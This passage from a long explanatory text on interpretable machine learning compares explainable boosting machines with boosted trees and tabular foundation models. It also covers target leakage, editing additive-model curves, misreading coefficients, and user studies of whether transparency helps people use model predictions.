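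The study didn't include a black-box model, so its results don't show how much less accurate white-box models are. An EBM that beats eight other interpretable methods might still be much less accurate than boosted trees.

### A heart attack study and its leaked answers

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, followed nearly the same procedure as the one above. They used a 2022 American health survey with 442,067 respondents, 5.7% of whom said a doctor had told them they'd had a heart attack. They trained ten kinds of model to identify these people from their other answers. Before fitting any of the models, they set a margin of 0.005 in AUC for the EBM.

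They were suspicious of an AUC of about 0.89 that dozens of earlier studies of the same survey had reported. The usual features included a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and whether the person had ever had a chest scan. Doctors often make that diagnosis and order that scan because of a heart attack. This is target leakage, meaning that the features contain information that exists only because the outcome has already happened. A model can score well by using that information and still be useless for screening people with undiagnosed heart disease.

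| Model | AUC with all 39 features | AUC without the two leaking features |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8930 | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| TabICL (pretrained network) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

Removing the two leaking features lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. The ten models then differed by at most 0.0045, less than a tenth of that drop. Anyone who compared an EBM trained on the clean features with a published black-box model trained on the leaking ones would have attributed a loss of 0.05 to transparency, which actually lowered AUC by about 0.001.

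The EBM's loss was within the margin against all nine alternatives. Plain logistic regression trailed CatBoost by only 0.0034, so for many purposes even the EBM may be more complicated than necessary. The result held when Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied the unchanged models to 430,755 people from the following year's survey (2023), using features from both years. The EBM had an AUC of 0.8395, compared with 0.8410 for CatBoost.

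AUC measures only how well a model ranks people, though. The researchers had trained most of the models to give extra weight to the rare heart attack cases, so their predicted risks were off by 23 to 29 percentage points on average. Retraining the EBM without the extra weight reduced its error to 0.3 points. A developer who plans to show patients a probability needs to set a margin for calibration as well.

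Some leakage probably remains. For instance, the survey includes a question about how recently people had a check-up, and someone who has had a heart attack is likely to see doctors more often. The data also come from a single survey with noisy, self-reported answers, where the Rashomon argument gives reason to expect small differences. By late 2026, the pretrained networks in the study, TabICL and TabPFN v2, had successors that were much stronger on standard benchmarks.

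### What tabular foundation models have changed

TabICL and TabPFN are tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on an enormous number of tables, many of them artificial. Such a model takes a new table's labelled rows as input, together with the new cases, and predicts outcomes for those cases without further training. It is a black box by any usual definition, because each prediction depends on millions of weights and on all the labelled rows.

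The best-known comparison of these models is TabArena, a public leaderboard that its maintainers keep updating. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They rejected, among others, duplicates, tables made from images, artificial data and datasets with fewer than 500 training rows. For most methods, they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives, and combined the results of several settings into an ensemble. The EBM's own developers supplied its range of settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain its results.

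TabArena ranks methods with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A method gains points by beating others on the same data, and a default random forest has 1,000 points by definition. The expected share of wins depends only on the difference d between two ratings:

share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%.

In September 2026 the company Prior Labs released TabPFN-3.5. Its own results, in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), gave the model a rating of 1,866, compared with 1,394 for the best version of CatBoost. A variant that uses extra computation on each table came first, with 1,910. The company's tables leave out EBMs and linear models. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a report on a competing model by its developers, includes both in the full leaderboard from late October. By then two newer foundation models,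 Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2, had overtaken the standard TabPFN-3.5, with ratings of 1,957 and 1,948 compared with its 1,859.

The best version of the EBM had 1,254 points and the best linear model 988. The EBM ranked above the best random forest, at 1,173, but below tuned boosted trees, at about 1,360 to 1,410. On these datasets, it therefore rivaled only one of the two kinds of black box that InterpretML's developers hoped it would. The ratings imply that the EBM would beat TabPFN-3.5 about 3% of the time.

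### From Elo gaps to errors

Elo ratings count wins regardless of their size, so a model that loses 97% of comparisons may be only slightly worse than its competitors. A model that is always worse by 0.0001 gets the same rating as one that is always worse by 0.1.

TabArena has another measure, improvability, that says more about size. *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives the formula:

improvability = (method's error - best method's error) / method's error.

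On the 38 classification datasets, the EBM's average improvability was 22.1% and CatBoost's was 19.0%. If the EBM had an AUC of 0.900 on a dataset, its error would be 0.100 and the best method's error would be 22.1% lower, or about 0.078. That is 19.0% below an error of about 0.096, so CatBoost's AUC would be about 0.904. The table below applies the same calculation to other methods. It also covers the 13 datasets with numerical targets, using an imaginary task on which the EBM's typical error is $10,000.

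| Method | EBM's expected wins, classification | AUC if the EBM has 0.900 | EBM's expected wins, numerical targets | Typical error if the EBM's is $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | 3% | 0.919 | under 1% | $8,400 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 4% | 0.914 | under 1% | $8,600 |
| CatBoost | 36% | 0.904 | 11% | $9,300 |
| Linear model | 79% | 0.885 | 98% | $13,600 |

These conversions are rough because they treat averages over many datasets as if they described one, and because some of the classification datasets have more than two classes and use a different measure of error. They still make the ratings easier to interpret. CatBoost beats the EBM on nearly nine in ten numerical comparisons, but its typical error is only about 7% smaller.

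On classification, Rudin's position holds up fairly well against boosted trees, since an average loss of around 0.004 would fit within the margin of the heart attack study. It is harder to defend against the newest foundation models, whose advantage is three to five times as large. The loss of accuracy is also larger for numerical targets. The EBM led the white-box models on these targets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, but on TabArena it falls furthest behind the black boxes on them.

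The choice of white-box form can matter more than the choice between a white box and boosted trees. In this example, replacing CatBoost with an EBM lowers AUC by about 0.004, and replacing the EBM with a linear model lowers it by another 0.015. A team that concludes readable models aren't accurate enough after trying only logistic regression has skipped the most useful comparison, which is with a model like the EBM.

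Percentage reductions in error can also make small differences look large. Prior Labs points out that much of the remaining gap between *TabPFN-3.5* and a rival came from two datasets, one on contaminants in hazelnut spread and one on Polish company bankruptcies. Several models had an AUC above 0.997 on both. If a model has an AUC of 0.997, cutting its error by 20% raises the AUC by 0.0006.

The EBM's rating may slightly overstate how accurate readable models are. By default, TabArena averages eight copies of each method, each trained on different parts of the data, and its best EBM entry also combines several settings. For numerical targets, an average of EBMs is still a sum of curves and heat maps, though it may have more of them. For yes-or-no targets, an average of probabilities is no longer a simple sum on the log-odds scale, so nobody could read it like a single EBM. The EBM with default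 settings, which is also an average of eight copies, was rated 1,191.

A more important limit is that TabArena includes only tables for which a random split makes sense, whereas hospitals and banks usually need predictions about later cases or new places. BeyondArena, a related benchmark of 142 datasets, includes such tasks. Based on the ratings Cheng and colleagues reported, TabPFN-3.5 would beat CatBoost about 93% of the time on TabArena's classification datasets but 77% of the time on BeyondArena's. Prior Labs itself found that tuned neural networks still did best on very large tables and when the test cases came from new groups or later dates. BeyondArena's results tables don't include the EBM, so how its accuracy compares under those conditions is unknown.

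Even developers who would never deploy a foundation model can use one as a benchmark. In Prior Labs's tests, TabPFN-3.5 took about two seconds to fit 1,000 training rows, compared with 22 minutes for CatBoost with a full search of its settings, though TabPFN-3.5 ran on a graphics processor. The licence for the published weights allows testing and internal benchmarking but forbids commercial use without a separate agreement.

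### Building a readable predictor with a foundation model's help

If the white-box model loses more accuracy against the yardstick than the margin allows, the developer doesn't have to choose between the two models right away. Several recent methods use a foundation model to build a more readable predictor, though they differ in how much of that predictor stays hidden.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) introduced TICL3, which produces a separate linear formula for each case. The foundation model TabICLv2 first predicts the outcome of every training case without seeing that case's own label. TICL3 fits one linear model to these predictions across the whole dataset. For a new case, it finds the training cases whose TabICLv2 representations are most similar to the new case's, and fits a second linear model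 to the first model's errors on those cases, giving closer cases more weight. The sum of the two linear models is the formula that makes the prediction.

Suppose the shared model gives each missed payment a weight of 0.05 in predicting default, and the local correction adds 0.02. If an applicant has three missed payments and the average is one, this feature contributes (3 - 1) × (0.05 + 0.02) = 0.14 to the applicant's score. The score is exactly the sum of a baseline and the contributions of all the features. The method then limits scores to between 0 and 1 and rescales the results to get probabilities.

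Across 386 tests on classification datasets, TICL3 was 1.1 percentage points behind TabICLv2 on average, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of them. That is a small loss in exchange for an explicit formula. But TabICLv2 is no longer near the top of TabArena, where TabPFN-3.5 would beat it in about five out of six classification comparisons, so the gap between TICL3 and the best black-box model is probably larger.

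The formula is exact, but as Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge, the contributions don't show how the features influenced the choice of similar cases or the fitted weights. This matters to an applicant who wants to know what would happen if she paid off a debt. Changing her debt could also change which past borrowers the network selects as similar to her, and therefore every weight in the formula, so she can't just multiply the old weight by the new amount. An auditor also has no complete model to read, only a new formula for each person.

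KernelICL, which Eisenberg and colleagues compare with their own method, uses a foundation model to set the weight of each labelled case in a prediction. A loan officer could see that three past borrowers counted heavily towards refusing an applicant and look up their files. But KernelICL has no formula that links the applicant's features to the result, so the officer would have to guess why the network matched the applicant with those borrowers. This may suit fields in which experts already reason from precedents, but it's a poor fit for a lender who has to say which facts counted against someone.

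Interaction distillation leaves the least hidden. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, the network only helps to choose which features to combine, and the final predictor is an ordinary GAM with those interactions. Users can read every curve and interaction term, and the institution can publish the model and run it without the network. It remains unclear why the network's output favors one interaction over another, but this is a much smaller problem because the developer can test each proposed interaction by removing it and measuring the loss on validation data. Experts can also reject an interaction that makes no sense to them. However, only the patterns that fit into a GAM can be carried over from the network, so some of its extra accuracy may be lost.

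Interaction distillation is the most sensible of these methods to try first when a court or hospital has to publish the model and apply it consistently. The developer should also fit an EBM with automatically selected pairs on the same data splits, and keep the interactions found through the network only if they improve meaningfully on that EBM.

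## How developers find faults in a readable model, and how they misread it

Test scores can't reveal a fault that the training and test data share. Caruana (2017) illustrated this in a talk with an imaginary model trained on data from a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95 on test data. He said a hospital couldn't safely use the model until an expert could understand and edit it. He then discussed a pneumonia study from the mid-1990s.

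### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a study that compared several methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A method that learned if-then rules was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

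Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule that asthma lowers risk described the records correctly, but it would have been dangerous to use when deciding whom to admit. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that gives them a 5% risk is right on the test data, because the test patients had intensive care too. If a hospital uses the model to send 1,000 such patients home, 200 of them will die instead of 50.

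The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed it, for example by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they decided not to use the networks, because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive unusually intensive care, for instance, and a network could have learned from this that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

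A developer could also have found the asthma pattern in a black box by changing patients' asthma entries, but only after suspecting it.

### What the additive model exposed

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairwise terms, the method behind the EBM, on data from the study. They used 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing, with 46 features for each patient. About 11% of the patients had died. The model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The researchers didn't retrain a neural network, but the original ones had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the readable model's AUC was probably close to theirs.

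The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph. An expert could delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Because each graph's values average to zero, deleting one leaves the average score unchanged.

Other graphs showed problems that had gone unnoticed in the original study. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate was nearly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. The dataset apparently used 0 for both normal and unmeasured heart rates, and 91% of patients had a 0. A hospital that entered the actual number for a normal heart rate would have given the model a value absent from its training data. The test score did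 not reveal this problem because the test data used the same code.

### Better data for the New York grid

Rudin argues that reading a model leads to better data, drawing on her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The team used free-text trouble tickets and accounting records of cables from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The significant gains came from interpreting the results, reprocessing the data and training again, which also exposed false assumptions about how the data were generated. The most accurate models the team found were sparse and used meaningful features.

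One part of the project ranked tens of thousands of Manhattan manholes by their vulnerability to fires, explosions and smoke. *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) describes a tool that profiled manholes and helped the team remove outliers and features that only seemed predictive. According to AIhub's *AAAI2022 invited talk Cynthia Rudin on interpretable machine learning* (2022), in a test on unseen data, the electricity company could have prevented up to 44% of manhole events by acting on the top tenth of the list. A random tenth of the manholes would have accounted for about 10% of events.

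Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, explains that if a model is already close to the best accuracy its features allow, changing the algorithm that combines them will help little, and the developer has to measure something new to improve it. She describes how to check this by comparing the model with a naive prediction and with the best available algorithm. Suppose a naive prediction is wrong 40% of the time, a readable model 26% and the best black box 25%. The readable model already achieves 14 of the black box's 15 percentage points of improvement, so finding a missing feature is likely to help more than switching to the black box.

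The grid project is one team's experience, and it doesn't show how much a team using a black-box model would have gained from cleaning the same data. But cleaning takes time, and meaningful features in a model make it easier to see where to start.

### An X-ray network that could recognize the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a similar problem in a model that nobody could read. They had 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems and trained a neural network on images from two of them, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana.

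About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH images. Ranking the images by hospital alone, without looking at the lungs, therefore predicted pneumonia fairly well, with an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to recognize the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

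To test whether this affected the pneumonia predictions, the researchers built training sets with controlled rates of pneumonia at each hospital. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had it, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9% had it at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using signs of which hospital an image came from.

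The same thing can happen within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A network could tell the two departments apart perfectly. The researchers noticed the difference between the scanners only after looking through images by hand. In tabular data, the scanner would be a column whose weight a developer could read in the model, but an image network has no such column, and the one in this study had almost seven million parameters. Such clues are also hard to remove. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that networks for diagnosing COVID-19 still learned to use signs of an image's source after the researchers had eliminated many of them.

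Testing at another hospital revealed the fault here without anyone reading the network, but it wouldn't reveal every fault. Zech and colleagues mention that X-rays of collapsed lungs often show the chest tube that doctors inserted to treat them. A network that relies on the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, the ones who need a diagnosis. The asthma rule would have passed the same kind of test wherever doctors sent asthmatic patients to intensive care.

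### Editing a curve by hand

Developers who find a fault in an additive model can change the shape function directly. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, which lets them do this in a web browser. The user selects part of a curve and can then move it up or down, replace it with a straight line, or set it to a neighbouring value or to zero. Another command makes the selected part always rise or always fall while changing it as little as possible.

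A doctor on the team used the tool on a model that predicted whether children should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was built from the records of 26,564 patients. Its curve for body temperature had a peak at about 96°F, which the doctor replaced with a straight line because there was no physiological reason for a child at 96°F to be at higher risk than one at 95°F. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors had delayed treating these children to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The doctor flattened the dip because it could make sick children look healthier than they were.

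These edits reflect a judgment about which mistakes are worse. The blood pressure curve fell at very low readings, many of which were probably measurement errors. The doctor raised this part of the curve, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer cases of sepsis. Wang and colleagues note that they might have made the opposite choice for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

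### Retesting after an edit

Overall accuracy is a poor test of an edit. Wang and colleagues also edited a model of the pneumonia data, in which predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100. They raised the predicted risk for these patients to match that of slightly younger ones. The edited model made two fewer correct predictions in a sample of 5,000 patients, so accuracy fell by only 0.0004. But the edit affected just 28 of those patients, and accuracy among them fell by 2/28, or about 7 percentage points. Those affected were disproportionately women, who live longer on average.

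A developer should therefore recalculate the scores for everyone, for the cases in the edited range, and for groups such as women and men. GAM Changer shows these scores and lists the features whose values are most unusual among the affected cases. The developer should also check whether the predicted probabilities still match the outcomes and look for pairwise terms that include the edited feature. If a model has a term for asthma and age together, for example, deleting the asthma curve leaves part of asthma's effect in place.

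The checks should use data held out from training. Wang and colleagues used samples of the training data in their two medical examples, which is convenient for spotting accidents but a weak test of accuracy.

Even a good test set can't show whether removing the asthma effect was right, because its asthmatic patients also received intensive care. The edited model will probably score slightly worse on them. The hospital has to justify the edit with medical evidence and then monitor patient outcomes. Wang and colleagues planned a study of patient outcomes for the sepsis model. Their tool also saves every edit with the time and a note of the reason, so that someone else can review or undo it later.

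### Features that share or swap credit

The most basic mistake in reading an additive model is to treat each curve as the effect of one feature when several features carry the same information. Suppose a model predicts income, and the data describe schooling in three columns: years of education, highest qualification and age on leaving school. Moving from low to high values of all three raises the score by 1.2, and training happens to assign 0.4 to each column. If a person's current age contributes 0.7, it ranks as the most important feature, even though schooling contributes 1.2 in total.

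A model can also attribute one feature's effect to another. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) shows this with artificial data in which feature X5 directly affected the target and feature X3 affected it only through other features. X5 was roughly the square of X3. An additive model that used X5 and two other features had a typical error of 0.528, and replacing X5 with X3 raised the error to 0.539. Random noise in the target made an error of about 0.5 unavoidable, so the two models were almost equally good. Someone who saw only the second model could easily conclude that X3 directly affected the target.

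Editing one term is less effective when correlated features share credit. Suppose most asthmatic patients in a dataset also have chronic lung disease, and the model gives asthma a contribution of -0.3 and lung disease -0.2. Deleting the asthma term still leaves these patients with -0.2 from lung disease, which may have the same cause. Removing the asthma column and retraining could be worse, since the lung disease term might then move most of the way to -0.5. It's safer to keep both features during training, then review and edit their terms together.

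### Different curves with the same predictions

Correlated features can even make a curve slope the wrong way. Suppose a shop sells square stone slabs for $2 per square foot, and a developer fits an additive model of the price using width and area. In one model, width contributes nothing and area contributes

2 × area.

In another model, width contributes 5 × width² and area contributes -3 × area. A slab 3 feet wide has an area of 9 square feet, and both models predict $18, since 5 × 9 - 3 × 9 = 18. The models agree on every square slab, but in the second model a larger area lowers the price. If the shop starts selling rectangular slabs, one that is 2 feet wide and 4 feet long should cost $16. The first model predicts this correctly, while the second predicts -$4.

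This is an example of concurvity, which occurs when a curve for one feature can be closely matched by a sum of curves for the others. Shifting each curve so that it averages zero doesn't solve the problem, because it only stops a model from adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another.

Some researchers have tried to reduce concurvity by penalizing correlation between the curves during training, but Zhang and colleagues find that this has limits. If two features are identical, the penalty leaves only one of them in the model, and which one is arbitrary. In another example, the penalty made two curves less correlated, but they still depended on each other nonlinearly, so the separate effect of each feature was no clearer. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several good models instead of one. If area raises the price in some models and lowers it in others, an expert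 can see that the data don't show which is right, and may know enough about stone slabs to choose.

### Coefficients read as causes

A readable model shows exactly how its predictions depend on the features, but Caruana and colleagues warn against assuming that outcomes depend on them in the same way. A second model, which predicted whether patients would soon return to hospital, assigned a lower risk to people with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year. Many of them were dialysis patients, who came once or twice a week and got their main care that way. It makes sense to use this pattern for prediction, but it doesn't follow that a hospital could protect other patients by giving them 100 appointments.

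A coefficient can also be misleading when the feature is a cause of the outcome. Suppose a model of heart disease adds 0.10 to a patient's risk score for each kilogram of body weight and subtracts 0.05 for each weekly hour of exercise. If an extra hour of exercise also makes the patient 2 kilograms lighter, the score falls by 0.05 for the exercise and 0.20 for the weight loss, a total of 0.25. A doctor might take the exercise coefficient for the whole effect and expect a fall of only 0.05, but that coefficient leaves out the part of the effect that passes through weight.

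In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, Zapata Gonzalez (2026) proposes a way to handle such cases. The developer first draws a diagram of which features cause which others, then fits a readable model for each feature that has causes in the diagram. To predict how more exercise would affect the risk, the computer first predicts the new weight, then uses it to predict the risk. The accuracy of the prediction depends on the diagram, and Zapata Gonzalez acknowledges that in practice nobody can confirm a diagram is exactly right. But a doctor can inspect the diagram and dispute an arrow.

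### How data scientists used the graphs

Expertise in machine learning doesn't reliably prevent misreadings. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built six such problems into an exercise about predicting whether people earned more than $50,000. Eleven other data scientists explored the data and a trained model. Six used an additive model from InterpretML, and five used SHAP, a post hoc method, with boosted trees.

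| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Average age of 38 filled in for a tenth of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Data from 1994, possibly unsuitable for use today | 10 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Too few misclassified cases to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

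Participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. The participants still rated their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. One who used the additive model saw the artificial spike at age 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Some trusted the tools partly because they were popular and publicly available.

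Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Each saw graphs from one of the two tools, and about half saw versions with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People with the additive model read the graphs more accurately and found the task less demanding than people with SHAP. They were also more sceptical of the model when the names had been rearranged.

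The additive model's advantage didn't make people much more careful about using it. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated the model more ready than not for deployment, and the nonsensical graphs made no significant difference to these ratings. Only 1.9% accurately described what the score axis meant on the graphs for single features, while nearly half didn't understand it at all. People who had used machine learning longer, or who read the graphs more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model.

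The survey participants couldn't explore the data themselves, and no real patient or borrower depended on their answers, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The comparison with SHAP also used two different models, though they were about equally accurate. Some of the researchers had helped develop InterpretML, which is a reason to treat its advantage over SHAP with some caution, but also makes their findings about misuse of their own tool more convincing.

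Wang and colleagues later watched seven data scientists use GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment. All seven already used additive models at work and had volunteered through the software's website, so they were probably more skilled and enthusiastic than most. They still disagreed about what to change. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than those with slightly more. Five participants thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the curve anyway, one of them because he didn't want to punish people for having no debt. Another left it unchanged, and a fourth wanted to consult finance experts first. One participant worried about how much freedom the tool gives: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

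### Checks before relying on a curve

A developer can catch many of these mistakes by checking the model in the following order:

1. **Refit the model on resampled data.** Draw new training sets at random from the original one, fit the model to each, and plot the curves together. Caruana and colleagues did this 100 times. The pneumonia curve for age jumped at 67 and again at 86, but the refitted curves varied more at 86, so that jump is more likely to be an accident of the sample. A pattern that appears in every refit can still be misleading. The asthma effect would probably survive this check, because it was really in the data.

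2. **Test for correlated features.** An ordinary table of correlations is a start, but it can miss curved relationships. If a feature is spread evenly between -1 and 1, its correlation with its own square is zero. It's better to try predicting each feature from the others with a flexible model. If this works well for a feature, remove it, refit the model and see which other curves change. Features that take over one another's credit should be read and edited as a group.

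3. **Compare the curves with what experts know.** The experts should write down the direction they expect for each important feature before they see its curve, because people easily find reasons for a pattern afterwards. One of Kaur's participants explained a higher predicted income for widowed people by saying that they were more likely to inherit assets. When a curve contradicts the experts, someone who knows how staff collected the data should look for a cause, such as a special code for missing values or a difference in treatment. If nobody finds one, the surprise may be a real discovery, so the developer shouldn't automatically edit it away.

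4. **Look for values with few cases.** Put a histogram of the training data under each curve. The pneumonia data had very few patients over 95, which may be why the predicted risk fell after 100. In the sepsis model, only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample had blood pressure more than 20 points below normal for their age. The developer can level the curve in such a range or have the software withhold the prediction and refer the case to a person. If the range contains no cases at all, as with heart rates between 40 and 120, the hospital needs to collect those values before it uses the model on patients who have them.

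## What users do with a model they can see into

Advocates of white-box models expect them to help users predict a model's output, follow that output when it is right, overrule it when it is wrong, and add facts the model lacks. The evidence for each benefit must be judged separately, because a user can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another.

### One model shown in four ways

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested the first three claims in four experiments with 3,800 people. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and number of bathrooms, and the same prediction, rounded to the nearest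 $100,000.

Only the presentation of the model varied. Some participants saw its coefficients and others saw a black box, and the model used either two features or all eight. The clear model with two features was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet - $260,000.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, 252 of whom had no model. Participants practiced on ten apartments, with the real prices revealed, and then judged twelve new ones. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

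The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model valued it at $1,190,000. The other, which was invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and both models valued it at about $1.5 million. The researchers found these weaknesses by reading the coefficients, which suggests that a visible formula can be useful to somebody who has time to study it.

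### Predicting the output

People who saw the clear two-feature model were much better at guessing its predictions. A random person from this group would have a smaller average error than a random person from the other groups about 73% of the time (50% would mean no difference), an estimate roughly converted from the published test statistic. But people who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even worse than those who saw a black box.

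People also seem to have remembered the short formula. In a pilot for a later experiment, people with the clear two-feature model made initial estimates that were closer to the model's predictions, before seeing those predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these people had learned how much a bathroom and a square foot each added to the prediction.

Expertise may not make up for a complicated display. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports a user study in which participants' accuracy with the curve and heat maps of an explainable boosting machine did not rise with their self-reported expertise. The study had only 25 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Still, there is little reason to extend findings about short models to long ones.

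### Following the model when it is right

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference in how closely people followed the predictions of the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box for the ten ordinary apartments. People with a model made better estimates than people without one, but on average they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

Participants said they were more confident in the clear two-feature model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this extra confidence did not show in their estimates. A survey about trust would therefore have misrepresented what they did. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, produced the same pattern of estimates, but the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

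The third experiment, with 1,000 people, asked for an estimate before and after the prediction. The researchers calculated

weight of advice = change in the person's estimate / gap between the first estimate and the prediction.

Someone who moves from $800,000 to $1,000,000 after seeing a prediction of $1,200,000 has moved halfway toward the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The weights again did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. It also made no difference whether the researchers attributed the black box's predictions to a model or to a human expert.

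Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested a more flexible white-box model on a different task. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals and earned a bonus for accuracy. About half saw the curves of a generalized additive model, and the rest weren't shown how it worked. Among those who had to choose between using the model and relying on themselves, 63.9% of the participants who had seen the curves chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who hadn't. This difference could easily be due to chance.

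Letting people change the model's predictions had a larger effect. When people could adjust each prediction by up to 50 rentals, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. Average error fell from 128 rentals to 110, mainly because more people used the model, which had an average error of about 80 on its own.

People who saw the curves had a slightly lower average error, 109 rentals compared with 116, but this difference wasn't significant either. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to reliably detect an effect that small, so the curves may help a little. Participants saw the curves only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and a loan officer who works with the same curves every day might learn to use them better.

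### Overruling it when it is wrong

The most troubling result in the apartment experiments is that people who saw a clear model stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who saw a black box. The published analysis implies an average difference of about $37,000 on a prediction of $1.5 million. In the replication with lower prices, the difference was about $7,000 on a prediction of $150,000. These effects are modest, but most people would expect transparency to do the opposite.

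The results for the two-bathroom apartment were less consistent. The clear and black-box groups didn't differ significantly in how far they moved from the prediction, although the clear groups' estimates were further from the real price. People without a model did better on this apartment than people with one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two causes. One was information overload, in which people busy with the coefficients failed to notice the strange combination of rooms. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimates while looking at their own guesses of the model's prediction. People with the clear two-feature model had guessed its inflated price fairly well, while those with a black box had often assumed it would adjust for the odd layout and so had a lower number in front of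 them.

The third experiment fits this account. People estimated every price before they saw any model, and their own first estimates stayed on the screen. The groups shown a clear model were no worse than the others at correcting the model's mistakes.

A fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, no longer asked participants to guess the model's prediction. It included an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model valued at $1.14 million. Half the participants saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among those who didn't see it, people with the clear model again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices. The warning improved everyone's estimates, and the difference between the clear and black-box models was no longer significant among people who saw it.

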